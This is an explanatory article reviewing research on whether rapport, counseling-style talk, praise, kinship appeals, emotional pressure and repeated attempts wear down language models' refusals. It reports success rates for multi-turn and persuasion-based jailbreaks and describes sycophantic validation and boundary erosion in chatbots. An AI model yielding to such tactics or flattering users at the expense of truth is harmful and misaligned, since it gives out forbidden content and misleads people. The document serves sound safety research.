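# Can Rapport and Counseling-Style Talk Wear Down a Language Model's Refusals?

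## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to hold conversations and to refuse certain requests. People talk with them for hours, often about private troubles, and some worry that warmth in these conversations weakens the refusals. They think a user who sympathizes, confides and gently coaxes can get a model to do what it would have refused in the first message. The terms used to describe this worry come from psychotherapy, where counselors use listening and empathy to help people overcome their own resistance to change.

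The worry contains two claims. The stronger claim is that rapport, meaning a friendly, trusting tone that develops between the two parties in a conversation, itself makes a refusal less likely. The weaker claim is that long, warm conversations end in more lapses than short, businesslike ones, which could be true for reasons unrelated to warmth.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A refusal is when a model declines a request that its developer has trained it not to fulfil. Models acquire this ability late in training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict an enormous body of human writing, and nothing in that stage singles out a polite assistant with rules. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a program that can simulate many different characters. It argues that later training draws out and refines one of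 them, the Assistant.

Much of that refining works through comparisons between replies. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, give a compact example from counseling itself. They collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of twenty, answer each one in the role of a therapist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles. Where two replies to the same message differed by at least a point on average, the better one became the "chosen" reply and the worse one the "rejected" reply. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a single number, by minimising

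loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where x is the client's message, y_c the chosen reply, y_r the rejected one, r the score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two replies score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by two points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in whatever direction the judges preferred. In the last step the chat model itself writes eight replies to each message, the reward model ranks them, and further training makes replies like the best one more probable and replies like the worst one less so.

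The method raised a small Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o's replies from 29% to 87%, or to 77% when both had to write at similar length. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, using the same seven principles, so the win rate measures how well the model learned the scoring criteria. However, two professional therapists agreed with most of the verdicts based on these criteria, one with 184 of 200 and the other with 170.

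Developers can teach refusals with the same tools, either by ranking the reply that declines higher in the comparison or by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change its behaviour. Models also decline questions because they lack the answer, but only safety refusals, in which a model declines a dangerous request, bear on the question of rapport. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) notes that standard models learn the two kinds of refusal in separate training stages and from separate data. In its experiments, teaching both under one procedure with safety refusals first produced a model that refused dangerous requests reliably but lost much of its general ability, while teaching knowledge refusals first preserved that ability.

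Models learn to refuse during training, so how readily they refuse depends on how they were trained. On a set of test prompts grouped by country, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no link between a model's size and its rate of refusal. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was the most inclined to refuse outright, more so than much larger models, while an OLMo model of nearly the same size was the most compliant. These models are now old, but the finding is still a reason not to treat language models as one population, because a conversation that weakens one model's refusals may not affect another's.

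### What a conversation is, from the model's side

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads over several exchanges, so the model's input at the decisive request includes the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains that the interface is stateless, meaning that the user's program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. In the guide's example, the input for a two-word greeting is 12 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The input for the follow-up question is 30 tokens because it includes the greeting and Claude's answer. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, so the program doesn't have to resend it.

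So no mood or loyalty has to persist inside the model between messages. If rapport has an effect, it works through the transcript, which contains the user's kind words and the model's own kind replies. According to the same guide, a programmer may write Claude's earlier replies in the transcript. An experimenter can therefore keep the final request fixed, swap a warm history for a cool one, and see what changes, which nobody can do with a human client.

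Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a human or machine judge rules that the model gave the forbidden content. The rate depends heavily on the judge. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reproduces the instructions its human judges received for harmless requests that sound harmful. The judges were told to count a reply as a refusal if it withheld what the user had asked for, even if it looked helpful and offered general advice. This distinction matters more than usual in emotional conversations, because a model can reply warmly and at length without giving the requested content. A judge who goes by tone will wrongly record such a reply as a successful attack.

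### The borrowed techniques

Clinicians have a more demanding concept than rapport. Motivational interviewing, a counseling style that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit, begins with "engaging", which means establishing a helping relationship of mutual trust and respect. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, treats engaging as the precondition for the rest of the method. The manual also distinguishes acceptance from agreement, which everyday speech conflates. The counselor accepts the client by taking an active interest in the client's perspective, and may do so without agreeing with any particular thing the client says.

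Emotional validation rests on the same separation. It acknowledges that a feeling is understandable without requiring agreement with the belief or plan attached to it. The idea comes from Marsha Linehan, the founder of dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. *The who and what of validation* restates it as conveying that a person's responses make sense given that person's life and situation. Linehan's therapy constantly balances validation with pressure to change. Guidance from NHS Scotland suggests that therapists can do both by helping the patient separate an experience from the reasons given for it, the conclusions drawn from it and the actions based on it. For example, if a patient is hurt that a friend didn't ring and concludes, perhaps wrongly, that the friendship is over, the therapist can validate the hurt while asking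 about the conclusion.

Gradual disclosure means revealing personal or sensitive information step by step as trust grows. The standard account is Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory (1973), which compares the process to peeling an onion. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises the theory as saying that people start with peripheral facts and move towards the core of the self, where painful emotions such as fear lie deepest. *Personally speaking* reports from earlier work on human pairs that disclosure is also reciprocal, so when one person confides something, the other tends to respond with something about equally intimate.

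People also reciprocate disclosures from machines to some extent. *Disclosure decisions* describes an old experiment in which a computer told participants about its processor speed and said it was rarely used to its full potential, then asked about their biggest disappointment in life. Participants revealed more about themselves than when the computer only asked questions. Later results with chatbots are mixed, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites a case in which even deep, reciprocal disclosure by the machine produced no intimacy. All of these studies measured what people disclose to machines, not whether machines disclose anything in return when people confide in them.

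To reframe is to describe the same situation in terms that change how someone judges it. Most therapists use a 1974 definition from the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, which Mattila (2001) quotes in full in *Seeing Things in a New Light*. It requires the new frame to fit the facts of the situation at least as well as the old one did. In an example from SAMHSA's manual, a client complains that her husband nags about her drinking, and the counselor replies that he is worried about her but expresses it in a frustrating way. Both descriptions are true, but the second opens a different conversation. By this standard, a cover story, in which a user invents a reason why a request is harmless, is not reframing, though people often call it that. The Palo Alto group's own example is a little more manipulative than their definition suggests. In it, Tom Sawyer presents whitewashing a fence as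 a rare privilege, and his friends end up giving him their belongings for the chance to do his chore.

Among humans, the alliance between therapist and client correlates with the outcome of treatment. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of r = 0.278, with almost the same figure for therapy over the internet. The paper defines the alliance to include agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy as well as a personal bond. *Psychotherapy Works* translates the correlation as about 8% of the variation in outcomes, a modest but unusually consistent relationship.

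The finding is weak support for the claim about language models. It is a correlation, and researchers still dispute whether the alliance itself contributes to the outcome or merely reflects the state in which patients arrive and how treatment proceeds. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) addresses this dispute. The outcome also differs from the one in the claim. These patients improved in ways they had sought help for, and none of the 295 studies measured whether a client with a good therapist abandons a commitment that the client ought to keep.

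### Who is the client?

Discussions of "therapeutic" conversation with a model mix up two arrangements, and the techniques point in opposite directions in each.

In the more common arrangement, the user is the client and the model is the helper. The user talks about a problem and the model validates what they say, as its developer has usually trained it to do. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the post by Marks and colleagues, confirms that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Most people in this position want comfort and have no forbidden request in mind. If something goes wrong, it is probably that the model's sympathy turns into endorsement. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) call one version of this a validation spiral, in which a chatbot keeps affirming a person's hopelessness without ever offering another way to see it or something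 to do about it.

In the other arrangement, the user acts as the therapist. The user validates and reframes what the model says, invites it to talk about itself, and treats its caution as the problem to work through. Some users do this as a deliberate attack and others out of sincere concern for the system. The analogy with therapy is weaker than it looks, because the model hasn't sought help with a problem. Motivational interviewing presupposes a client with a goal, and under SAMHSA's manual a goal counts only once the client has named it.

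The comparison between counseling clients and chat models holds in one respect. Miller and Rollnick came to see resistance as ordinary ambivalence combined with a reaction to how the counselor is behaving, so arguing tends to increase it and listening tends to reduce it. Chat models have something structurally similar to this ambivalence, even if they have no feelings. Developers train them to do what users ask but also to decline some requests, and a borderline request triggers both tendencies. Experiments can test what leads a model to comply or refuse in such cases.

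A result from one arrangement does not carry over to the other. When the user is the client, the model's sympathetic replies accumulate in the transcript and may make similar replies more likely later. If the user plays therapist instead, much of the transcript is about the model, which could affect how it describes itself as much as what it will do.

### Refusals, corrections and boundaries

The word "yield" covers at least three failures. A model can give up a refusal, let stand a mistake it would otherwise have corrected, or cross a professional boundary by doing something a counselor should avoid, such as giving guarantees, posing as a clinician or promising to be someone's only companion. A gradual slide into the third kind of failure is usually called boundary erosion.

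Suppose a man who has lost his job spends an evening telling a chat model about his plan to open a bakery. The conversation is friendly, and he tells the model how frightened he is. Near the end, he asks it to reproduce three chapters of a copyrighted cookbook word for word, which its developer has trained it not to do. He also says that sourdough contains no gluten, which is false, and asks the model to promise that the bakery will succeed.

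The model might make the promise, because a promise is soothing, and still decline to copy the book. Or it might let the remark about gluten pass, because correcting a frightened man over a detail comes across as unkind in most of the writing it learned from, but still say honestly that no one can guarantee a business will succeed. Both combinations are possible because each answer depends on different training. Examples of declined requests teach the model not to copy the cookbook. Correcting the gluten remark takes knowledge and a willingness to contradict, and whether the model makes the promise depends on a sense of role that the developer may never have trained explicitly. An experiment that measured only the gluten answer might find that warmth made the model more likely to let the error pass, but it would not show whether warmth also made the model more likely to copy the cookbook.

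The measurements also differ. A researcher can check a factual answer against a key and a refusal against a definition, but identifying boundary erosion takes clinical judgement. Chandra and colleagues had raters with graduate training in clinical psychology label 150 stretches of simulated dialogue, then tested an automatic detector against those labels. When the detector flagged boundary erosion, it was right about two thirds of the time.

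Their main result shows that chatbots can do well on single-message tests and still fail in longer conversations. Three small open-source mental-health chatbots gave appropriate crisis resources in 85% to 92% of direct, single-message tests. Using simulated patients and a search procedure that steered conversations towards trouble, they found 67 distinct ways for longer conversations with the same chatbots to go wrong, nine of them through boundary erosion. Because the search was designed to find failures, the count doesn't measure how often real users would encounter them. The study did not include requests that a model ought to refuse, so it doesn't answer the cookbook question either.

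### Five explanations, and what would count against each

If warm conversations do end with the model yielding more often, five explanations could account for it. They can all be true at once, but each makes a claim that an experiment could contradict.

If rapport weakens refusals, the tendency may come from human writing. In novels, letters and film scripts, people who have grown close do each other favours and bend rules for each other, so a model trained to continue such text might continue a warm exchange with a concession. Marks and colleagues offer some support for this idea, since they regard the Assistant as roughly a character in a story that the model is writing, and recommend human-like reasoning about its psychology. But human writing also contains many affectionate people who hold firm, such as grandparents who say no to children they adore. If the tendency comes from pre-training,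 a model with no other training should write a concession more often after a warm conversation than after a neutral control, which has the same length and the same distance from the topic of the final request but no rapport. If rapport makes no difference to that model, the result would count against this explanation.

Another candidate is the comparison stage of training. If the people or programs that judge replies tend to prefer agreeable ones, training with the loss function above will make the model more agreeable, because truth and prudence affect the loss only through which reply won. The result is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Zhang and colleagues' scorecard shows how well-meant criteria could lead to this. Its first principle is that a reply should acknowledge and validate the client's feelings, and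 another is that it should avoid harmful content, but none of the seven headings concerns factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test their model for sycophancy.

*I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models said yes too often when asked whether the next reply in a dialogue should validate the speaker's feelings. On 200 utterances, half of them labeled "validate", the reported precision and recall imply that Llama 3.1 8B, given no examples, said yes to nearly all. Human judges also said yes too often, but less so, at about two thirds. The result doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. If the cause is the preferences of the judges who compare replies during training, the effect of warmth should be larger in the finished model than in the pre-trained one. It should also be larger for corrections and boundaries than for refusals,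 because developers supply many comparisons in which the reply that declines a dangerous request wins. An effect that is equally large before and after this training, or that appears only in refusals, would count against this explanation.

A third possibility is that the model is reasonably inferring the user's intent from the conversation. A question about opening a padlock without its key could come from a burglar or from the owner. After twenty messages about a late grandfather's trunk in the attic, the owner is more likely, and a locksmith would respond to the same cues. If the model is doing this, some of what looks like wearing down is the correct use of evidence, and the only weakness is that users can lie. This explanation predicts that the effect depends on the facts the user gives rather than on tone. The trunk story should help as much when told curtly in a single message as when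 told affectionately over an hour, and an hour of affectionate talk about unrelated matters should not help. Refusals of requests that would be harmful whoever made them should hardly change. If tone alone changed those refusals, inferred intent could not be the explanation.

The fourth explanation is persona drift, a model's movement away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. On this account, refusing is part of that character, so whatever weakens the character also weakens the refusals. Emotional talk might do this by shifting replies towards another character the model can play, such as a confidant or a lover, who has no reason to keep a developer's rules. Researchers can measure drift with the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how close the model is to its default assistant character. If the explanation is right, lapses should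 follow measured drift, and pushing the activity back should restore the refusals. Warmth itself would not matter, so a cool conversation that moved the model equally far from its usual character, through fiction for instance, should weaken refusals just as much. Refusals that give way while the measured character stays the same would be evidence against this explanation.

Length and repetition may be the hardest explanation to rule out. Long conversations put more text between the developer's instructions and the latest request, and they give the user more chances to ask. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth with no change in anyone's manner. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, twenty attempts give a 33% chance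 and fifty give 64%. A user who is kind throughout those fifty attempts will naturally credit the kindness. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an earlier refusal stays in the conversation and may make another refusal more likely. Even so, if length and repetition fully explain the effect, a warm conversation and a neutral control of the same length, with the same number of attempts, should succeed equally often. A clearly higher success rate for the warm conversation would refute that explanation, but comparing a warm conversation of fifty messages with a single cold request cannot test it.

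## Does friendly talk alone make a model easier to persuade?

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University found that a few friendly messages on unrelated subjects made models considerably more likely to change their answers. To isolate the effect of friendliness, they kept the arguments and everything else in the conversation the same. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers were studying whether language models that work together come to trust each other, and they treated openness to persuasion as one sign of trust.

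### A fixed argument after a friendly chat

In each conversation, one copy of a model was the subject, and another copy of the same model played a partner who tried to win the subject's trust. Only the partner was told, in its instructions, that it was taking part in an experiment, so its messages reached the subject as an ordinary user's would.

In one set of conversations, the partner made small talk until each side had sent three messages. The researchers gave some partners no advice on how to build rapport. They told others to show empathy, joke, give compliments, offer help, ask questions, confide something about themselves, or do all six. For another set, the researchers wrote six conversations of the same length and presented half the lines to the subject as its own earlier replies. They also changed the subject's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation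 begins, to describe the other party as, for example, a trusted confidant or a long-time collaborator. Some subjects got both such a prompt and the small talk.

The researchers then tried to change the subject's mind. They used 434 contested yes/no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, which depends partly on what counts as an atmosphere. They also asked which of two well-known political figures had done more good for humanity, using all 1,225 possible pairs of 50 figures.

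For each question, the researchers first asked the model in an empty conversation and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they told another copy of the model that answer and instructed it to argue for the opposite. They used this one challenge, word for word, in every condition. The model being tested read it after the small talk, after a scripted conversation, under a trusting system prompt, or with no lead-in. It then commented on the arguments and answered the question again. The attempt counted as successful if the new answer differed from the original.

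Fixing the challenge matters because rapport usually changes the persuader as well as the listener. Someone who has chatted with you for ten minutes knows what you care about and can choose arguments to suit. If the partner had written a fresh challenge after each chat, a higher success rate might only have meant better arguments. Here the copy that wrote the challenge never saw the chat. For a challenge c, the effect of a lead-in is

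effect = P(answer changes | lead-in, c) − P(answer changes | c)

and because c is the same text in both terms, any difference must come from the lead-in. The number of attempts is also the same, so a friendly partner doesn't get extra chances to succeed.

### How far the answers moved

The challenge often worked without any lead-in. It changed 36%, 60% and 78% of the answers to the contested questions in the three models, an average of 58%. For the politicians the figures were 23%, 32% and 61%, an average of 39%. In the final version of the paper, which appeared in July 2026, Buyl and colleagues give the average change from these baselines for every lead-in, in percentage points:

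| Lead-in | Contested questions | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, eight styles | +15.5 to +18.1 | +5.4 to +9.9 |
| Scripted conversation, six scripts | +9.3 to +16.1 | −0.2 to +8.7 |
| Trusting system prompt, four versions | +10.3 to +20.0 | +5.2 to +17.1 |
| Trusting system prompt and small talk | +17.9 to +25.4 | +9.3 to +16.4 |
| System prompt saying only that the other party is a language model | +1.2 | +1.1 |

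Small talk without any advice on style raised the average success rate on the contested questions by 17.4 points, from about 58% with the bare challenge to about 75%. The increase was smaller for the politicians, at 7.9 points. Small talk had an especially large effect on DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini was harder to persuade on the contested questions.

The style of the small talk made little difference. On the contested questions, partners who showed empathy added 18.1 points and partners who confided in the subject added 15.5. These two styles most resemble counseling, and they had the largest and smallest effects, with uninstructed small talk in between. Buyl and colleagues suggest that either the style of rapport doesn't matter or models can build rapport well without instructions. The second explanation is plausible, since developers already train chat models to be pleasant.

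The script results are harder to reconcile with the idea that closeness makes a model easier to persuade. Three of the scripts portray an established relationship, between podcast collaborators, gaming partners, and a therapist and client. These added 9 to 12 points on the contested questions and almost nothing on the politicians. The other three portray polite strangers who discuss their backgrounds, their interests or the news, and they added about 16 points on the contested questions and 4 to 9 on the politicians. The therapy script, which has the subject, as the client, thank the partner for helping with anxiety, was among the weakest of the six. With only one script for each relationship, the wording could account for the ranking. But if a deeper bond made models easier to persuade, the scripts with established relationships should have had the larger effects.

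They lean towards a simpler explanation, which the design can't rule out, that much of the effect may come from having had any earlier conversation. The comparison condition had none, so it was not a neutral control. The news script comes close to being one by accident, because it consists of polite questions about current events and sensible replies. On the contested questions, it worked as well as the script in which the two parties discover shared interests. But adding just any text to the model's input is not enough, since a one-line notice that the other party was a language model barely changed the answers.

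A smaller limitation is that the study counts any change from the original answer as persuasion but never tests friendly talk without a challenge. On finely balanced questions, some answers might have changed after the chat alone.

The largest shifts came from the trusting system prompts, but these shifts are weak evidence about rapport. Several prompts told the subject to welcome disagreement or be open to persuasion, so a subject that changed its answer was partly following instructions. Users of a chat product also can't normally rewrite the developer's system prompt.

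### Trust in words and trust with money

Buyl and colleagues also asked the subjects directly how much they trusted their partners. They adapted 18 questions about dependability, predictability and faith from a scale that psychologist John Rempel and his colleagues developed for couples. One question was whether the respondent feels secure in new situations because the partner will never let them down. Small talk raised the faith scores by 6.5 to 14.8 points out of 100, depending on its style, but hardly changed the dependability scores.

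In a third test, the subject decided how much money to entrust to its partner. The researchers ran twelve games, each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Most were variations on a standard economics experiment in which one player hands over money, the sum grows, and the other player decides whether to share the proceeds. At $10, every style of small talk raised the average share that subjects invested, by 3 to 11 points. At $100,000, the effect ranged from a 6-point rise to a 10-point fall. The largest fall followed conversations in which the partner had confided in the subject, although the same conversations had raised investment by 8 points at $10.

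DeepSeek-V3 was the model whose investments dropped significantly at higher stakes, and Buyl and colleagues infer that rapport had begun to cause distrust. The sample is small. With twelve games and three models, a single model switching from investing everything to nothing in one game moves the average by 2.8 points, so a fall of 10 points amounts to fewer than four such switches. Still, a drop makes sense, because a stranger who gets friendly and then asks for $100,000 resembles a con artist. If models learned from human writing that friends do each other favours, they may also have learned from its many warnings about con artists.

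Of the three measures of trust, the two persuasion tests agreed with each other but not with the questionnaire. Buyl and colleagues ranked their 24 lead-ins by how much each one raised each score and calculated the correlations between the rankings. The correlation between the two persuasion tests was 0.88, while those between the persuasion tests and the questionnaire scales ranged from −0.34 to 0.13. With only 24 lead-ins, values that small are hard to distinguish from zero, so the safest reading is that stated trust and persuadability were unrelated. In the clearest case, small talk made DeepSeek-V3 much easier to persuade but barely changed its questionnaire answers. Developers therefore can't find out whether a friendly user has gained influence over a model by asking the model.

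Buyl and colleagues restrict their conclusions to trust between language models, because every subject talked to a copy of itself. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since the subject usually had no way of knowing that its partner was a model. But the copy's small talk was fluent, tidy and similar in style to the subject's own writing, unlike most people's.

A more serious limit is that the study measured opinions rather than refusals. A model that changes its stated opinion about the moon's atmosphere has broken no rule, and the change may be justified. In the bakery example, the results are only loosely relevant to the gluten remark, because gluten is a matter of fact and the study's questions were chosen for being arguable. The results don't apply to the cookbook at all. Buyl and colleagues leave jailbreaking to future work. The usual tests of refusal don't fill the gap, because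 they label single prompts with no conversation before them, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Praise, kinship and refusals

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, measured refusals directly, though they used a sentence or two of persuasion instead of a friendly conversation. They tested seven principles of persuasion described by Robert Cialdini, a psychologist on their team. They wanted to see whether each principle made GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, more likely to insult the user or explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The model tends to refuse both requests. For every persuasive prompt, they wrote a control of similar length, tone and context that lacked the principle, and they ran each version 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the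 controls and 72.0% with the persuasive prompts.

Two of the seven principles resemble rapport. Liking means that people are readier to help someone they like, and the prompts appealed to it by praising the model. Unity means a sense of shared identity, and the prompts appealed to it by claiming a close bond, such as kinship. The results below come from this study and from a larger one that the same group published in May 2026:

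| Request | Liking: control → persuasive | Unity: control → persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Insult (2025) | 28.3% → 49.6% | 2.1% → 46.5% |
| Lidocaine (2025) | 99.9% → 99.6% | 29.6% → 54.2% |
| Six regulated substances (2026) | 19% → 26% | 23% → 45% |

Praise had no effect on the lidocaine request because the model already complied with the control almost every time. This points to a problem with the whole experiment, since compliance with the seven controls ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% even though the lidocaine request was essentially the same throughout. Incidental wording therefore changed compliance as much as any persuasive principle did. Meincke and colleagues warn that small variations in a prompt might change the results, and that the study does not rank the principles. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 points to 28. In a pilot with the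 larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped only about half the time, and otherwise the model already complied or refused almost every time.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in a follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026). They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason in writing before answering. They chose six substances from US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, and kept only cases where models had sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

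The overall effect of 16 points is less than half of what the group found in 2025, but the models and requests both changed, so the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved. Praise added only 7 points, tying with reciprocity, the appeal to a favour done, for the smallest effect of the seven. Unity, the appeal to kinship, added 22 points, but a person can claim kinship without warmth, so the weaker result for praise is probably the better guide to what friendliness does by itself.

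These percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary friendly user obtains a recipe, because the team deliberately chose substances on which the models were inconsistent. The figures also count partial answers, which name some chemical steps but leave out specific temperatures or measurements, according to Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they tend to do the opposite, and "compliance rates plummet". The researchers therefore had to make some of their appeals less conspicuous, so the prompts were not simply what a polite person might type. In the liking condition, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up".

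This reaction fits better with the idea that models draw inferences about the person they are talking to than with the idea that kind words simply push them towards yes. Praise followed immediately by a request for a controlled drug is a recognisable tactic, much like small talk followed by a request for $100,000. Neither experiment shows whether praise would look less suspicious after an hour of sincere conversation, because the Ghent group's conversations included no refusals and Meincke and colleagues studied refusals with almost no conversation.

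### Polite wording and emotional pressure

Several groups have tested whether a user's tone changes the quality of a model's answers and found small, inconsistent effects. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and put them to GPT-4o. It answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a gap of two questions in fifty. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, which generally did better with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording. The differences were significant only in a few humanities subjects, mainly philosophy and professional law, and Gemini showed none. When results were pooled across subjects, the effect of tone shrank substantially for every model. A later paper also titled *Mind Your Tone*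 (2026) found clear differences between models and cautions users against assuming that tone never matters.

None of these studies included a challenge or a forbidden request, so they don't contradict the Ghent results, but they do limit what those results can mean. If polite wording disrupted a model's knowledge in general, accuracy on ordinary questions would have fallen more than it did. Buyl and colleagues found their effect on debatable questions, with someone pressing for the opposite answer. This may be related to the detectable effect of tone in philosophy and law, where answers depend more on interpretation.

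Emotional pressure in a single message differs from both politeness and rapport. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 jailbreak prompts from online communities and tried many reworded versions on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Emotional manipulation succeeded in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.0% for all versions together. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the most susceptible model, it succeeded in 11.2%. Emotional appeals were the most successful strategy, but their success rate was still low, and padding a prompt with harmless text did nearly as well, at 4.4%, so the emotion itself probably added little. These results are weak support for the paper's conclusion that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat to current models. The success rate also depends on a strict definition of success. Gasmi and colleagues put 44.9% of all replies in a middle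 category for partial or ambiguous answers, and a judge who counted partial help as compliance, as Meincke and colleagues did in 2026, would have reported a higher rate.

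## Is it the rapport, or only more turns and more attempts?

The sceptical view of multi-turn jailbreaks is that most of their success comes from giving the user more chances, and that the earlier messages, kind or otherwise, do little else. If each independent try has a 10% chance of success, ten tries have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How far repetition goes by itself

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition without conversation. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. On a single try, the model fulfilled none of them. With 100 replies per request, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

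If every request had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean about 0.7% per try. At that rate, a model would get through a test of fifty single requests without a lapse about 71% of the time. A model can therefore have a perfect record on first replies and still be at considerable risk from anyone who keeps asking.

Requests don't all have the same chance of success, though, and the success rate over many tries depends on how those chances are spread. If 100 requests each have a 10% chance, ten tries at each will succeed at least once on about 65 of them. If ten requests always succeed and the other ninety never do, the average chance is still 10%, but ten tries succeed only on the same ten requests as one try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this effect in Llama 2 models when they varied the temperature,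 a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the success rate over 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Repetition can also rival much more elaborate methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods had reported a success rate of 88% for the best method against that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and some of the requests were not really harmful. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods using an equal number of calls to the model. On a Llama 3.1 model, repeated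 sampling trailed a more sophisticated method by 17 points after five calls but led it by 4.5 points after a hundred.

In these experiments, every try started afresh, with no earlier refusals in the transcript. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put 50 ambiguous cybersecurity questions from a public forum to eight models. The models complied 75.3% of the time when asked directly, but 57.8% of the time, about a quarter less often, when the researchers had written refusals of the same question into the transcript. If every further refusal cut the next try's chance of success by a quarter, starting from 10%, at least one of ten tries would succeed about a third of the time, compared with 65% if the chance stayed at 10%. So the sceptical argument applies better to a user who keeps opening new chats than to one who persists in a single conversation.

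### The same request with and without its history

If the back-and-forth of a conversation matters, condensing a jailbreak into one message should make it less effective. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, compared 537 jailbreak conversations with condensed versions on four models from 2024. They condensed each conversation in three ways, and across the twelve comparisons the condensed message did better in six and worse in six, with differences from −7.8 to +14.3 points. The best of the three versions beat the conversation on every model, but that comparison gives the condensed message three tries and the conversation only one.

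A condensed message contains none of the model's own replies, so success in these cases did not depend on the model gradually committing itself or returning the user's friendliness. The message did keep the user's side of the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the earlier messages were useless. *PsychJail* (2026), a study of psychological persuasion over several turns, gives another reason to doubt that a slow build-up is essential. Across its four models, successful attacks came, on average, between turns 1.20 and 1.37. But the attacking model's training rewarded early success, so the timing partly reflects that training.

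The best evidence that history matters comes from Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*. They took up a question from an earlier paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), about whether a jailbreak needs its conversational history at all. They sent the same final request with and without the preceding conversation, in 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. The attack success rates were as follows:

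| Model | Illegal activities: without → with history | Offensive content: without → with history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% → 33.5% | 88.0% → 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% → 59.4% | 73.8% → 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% → 43.9% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% → 24.1% | 78.8% → 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% → 14.4% | 71.2% → 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% → 1.7% | 0.6% → 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

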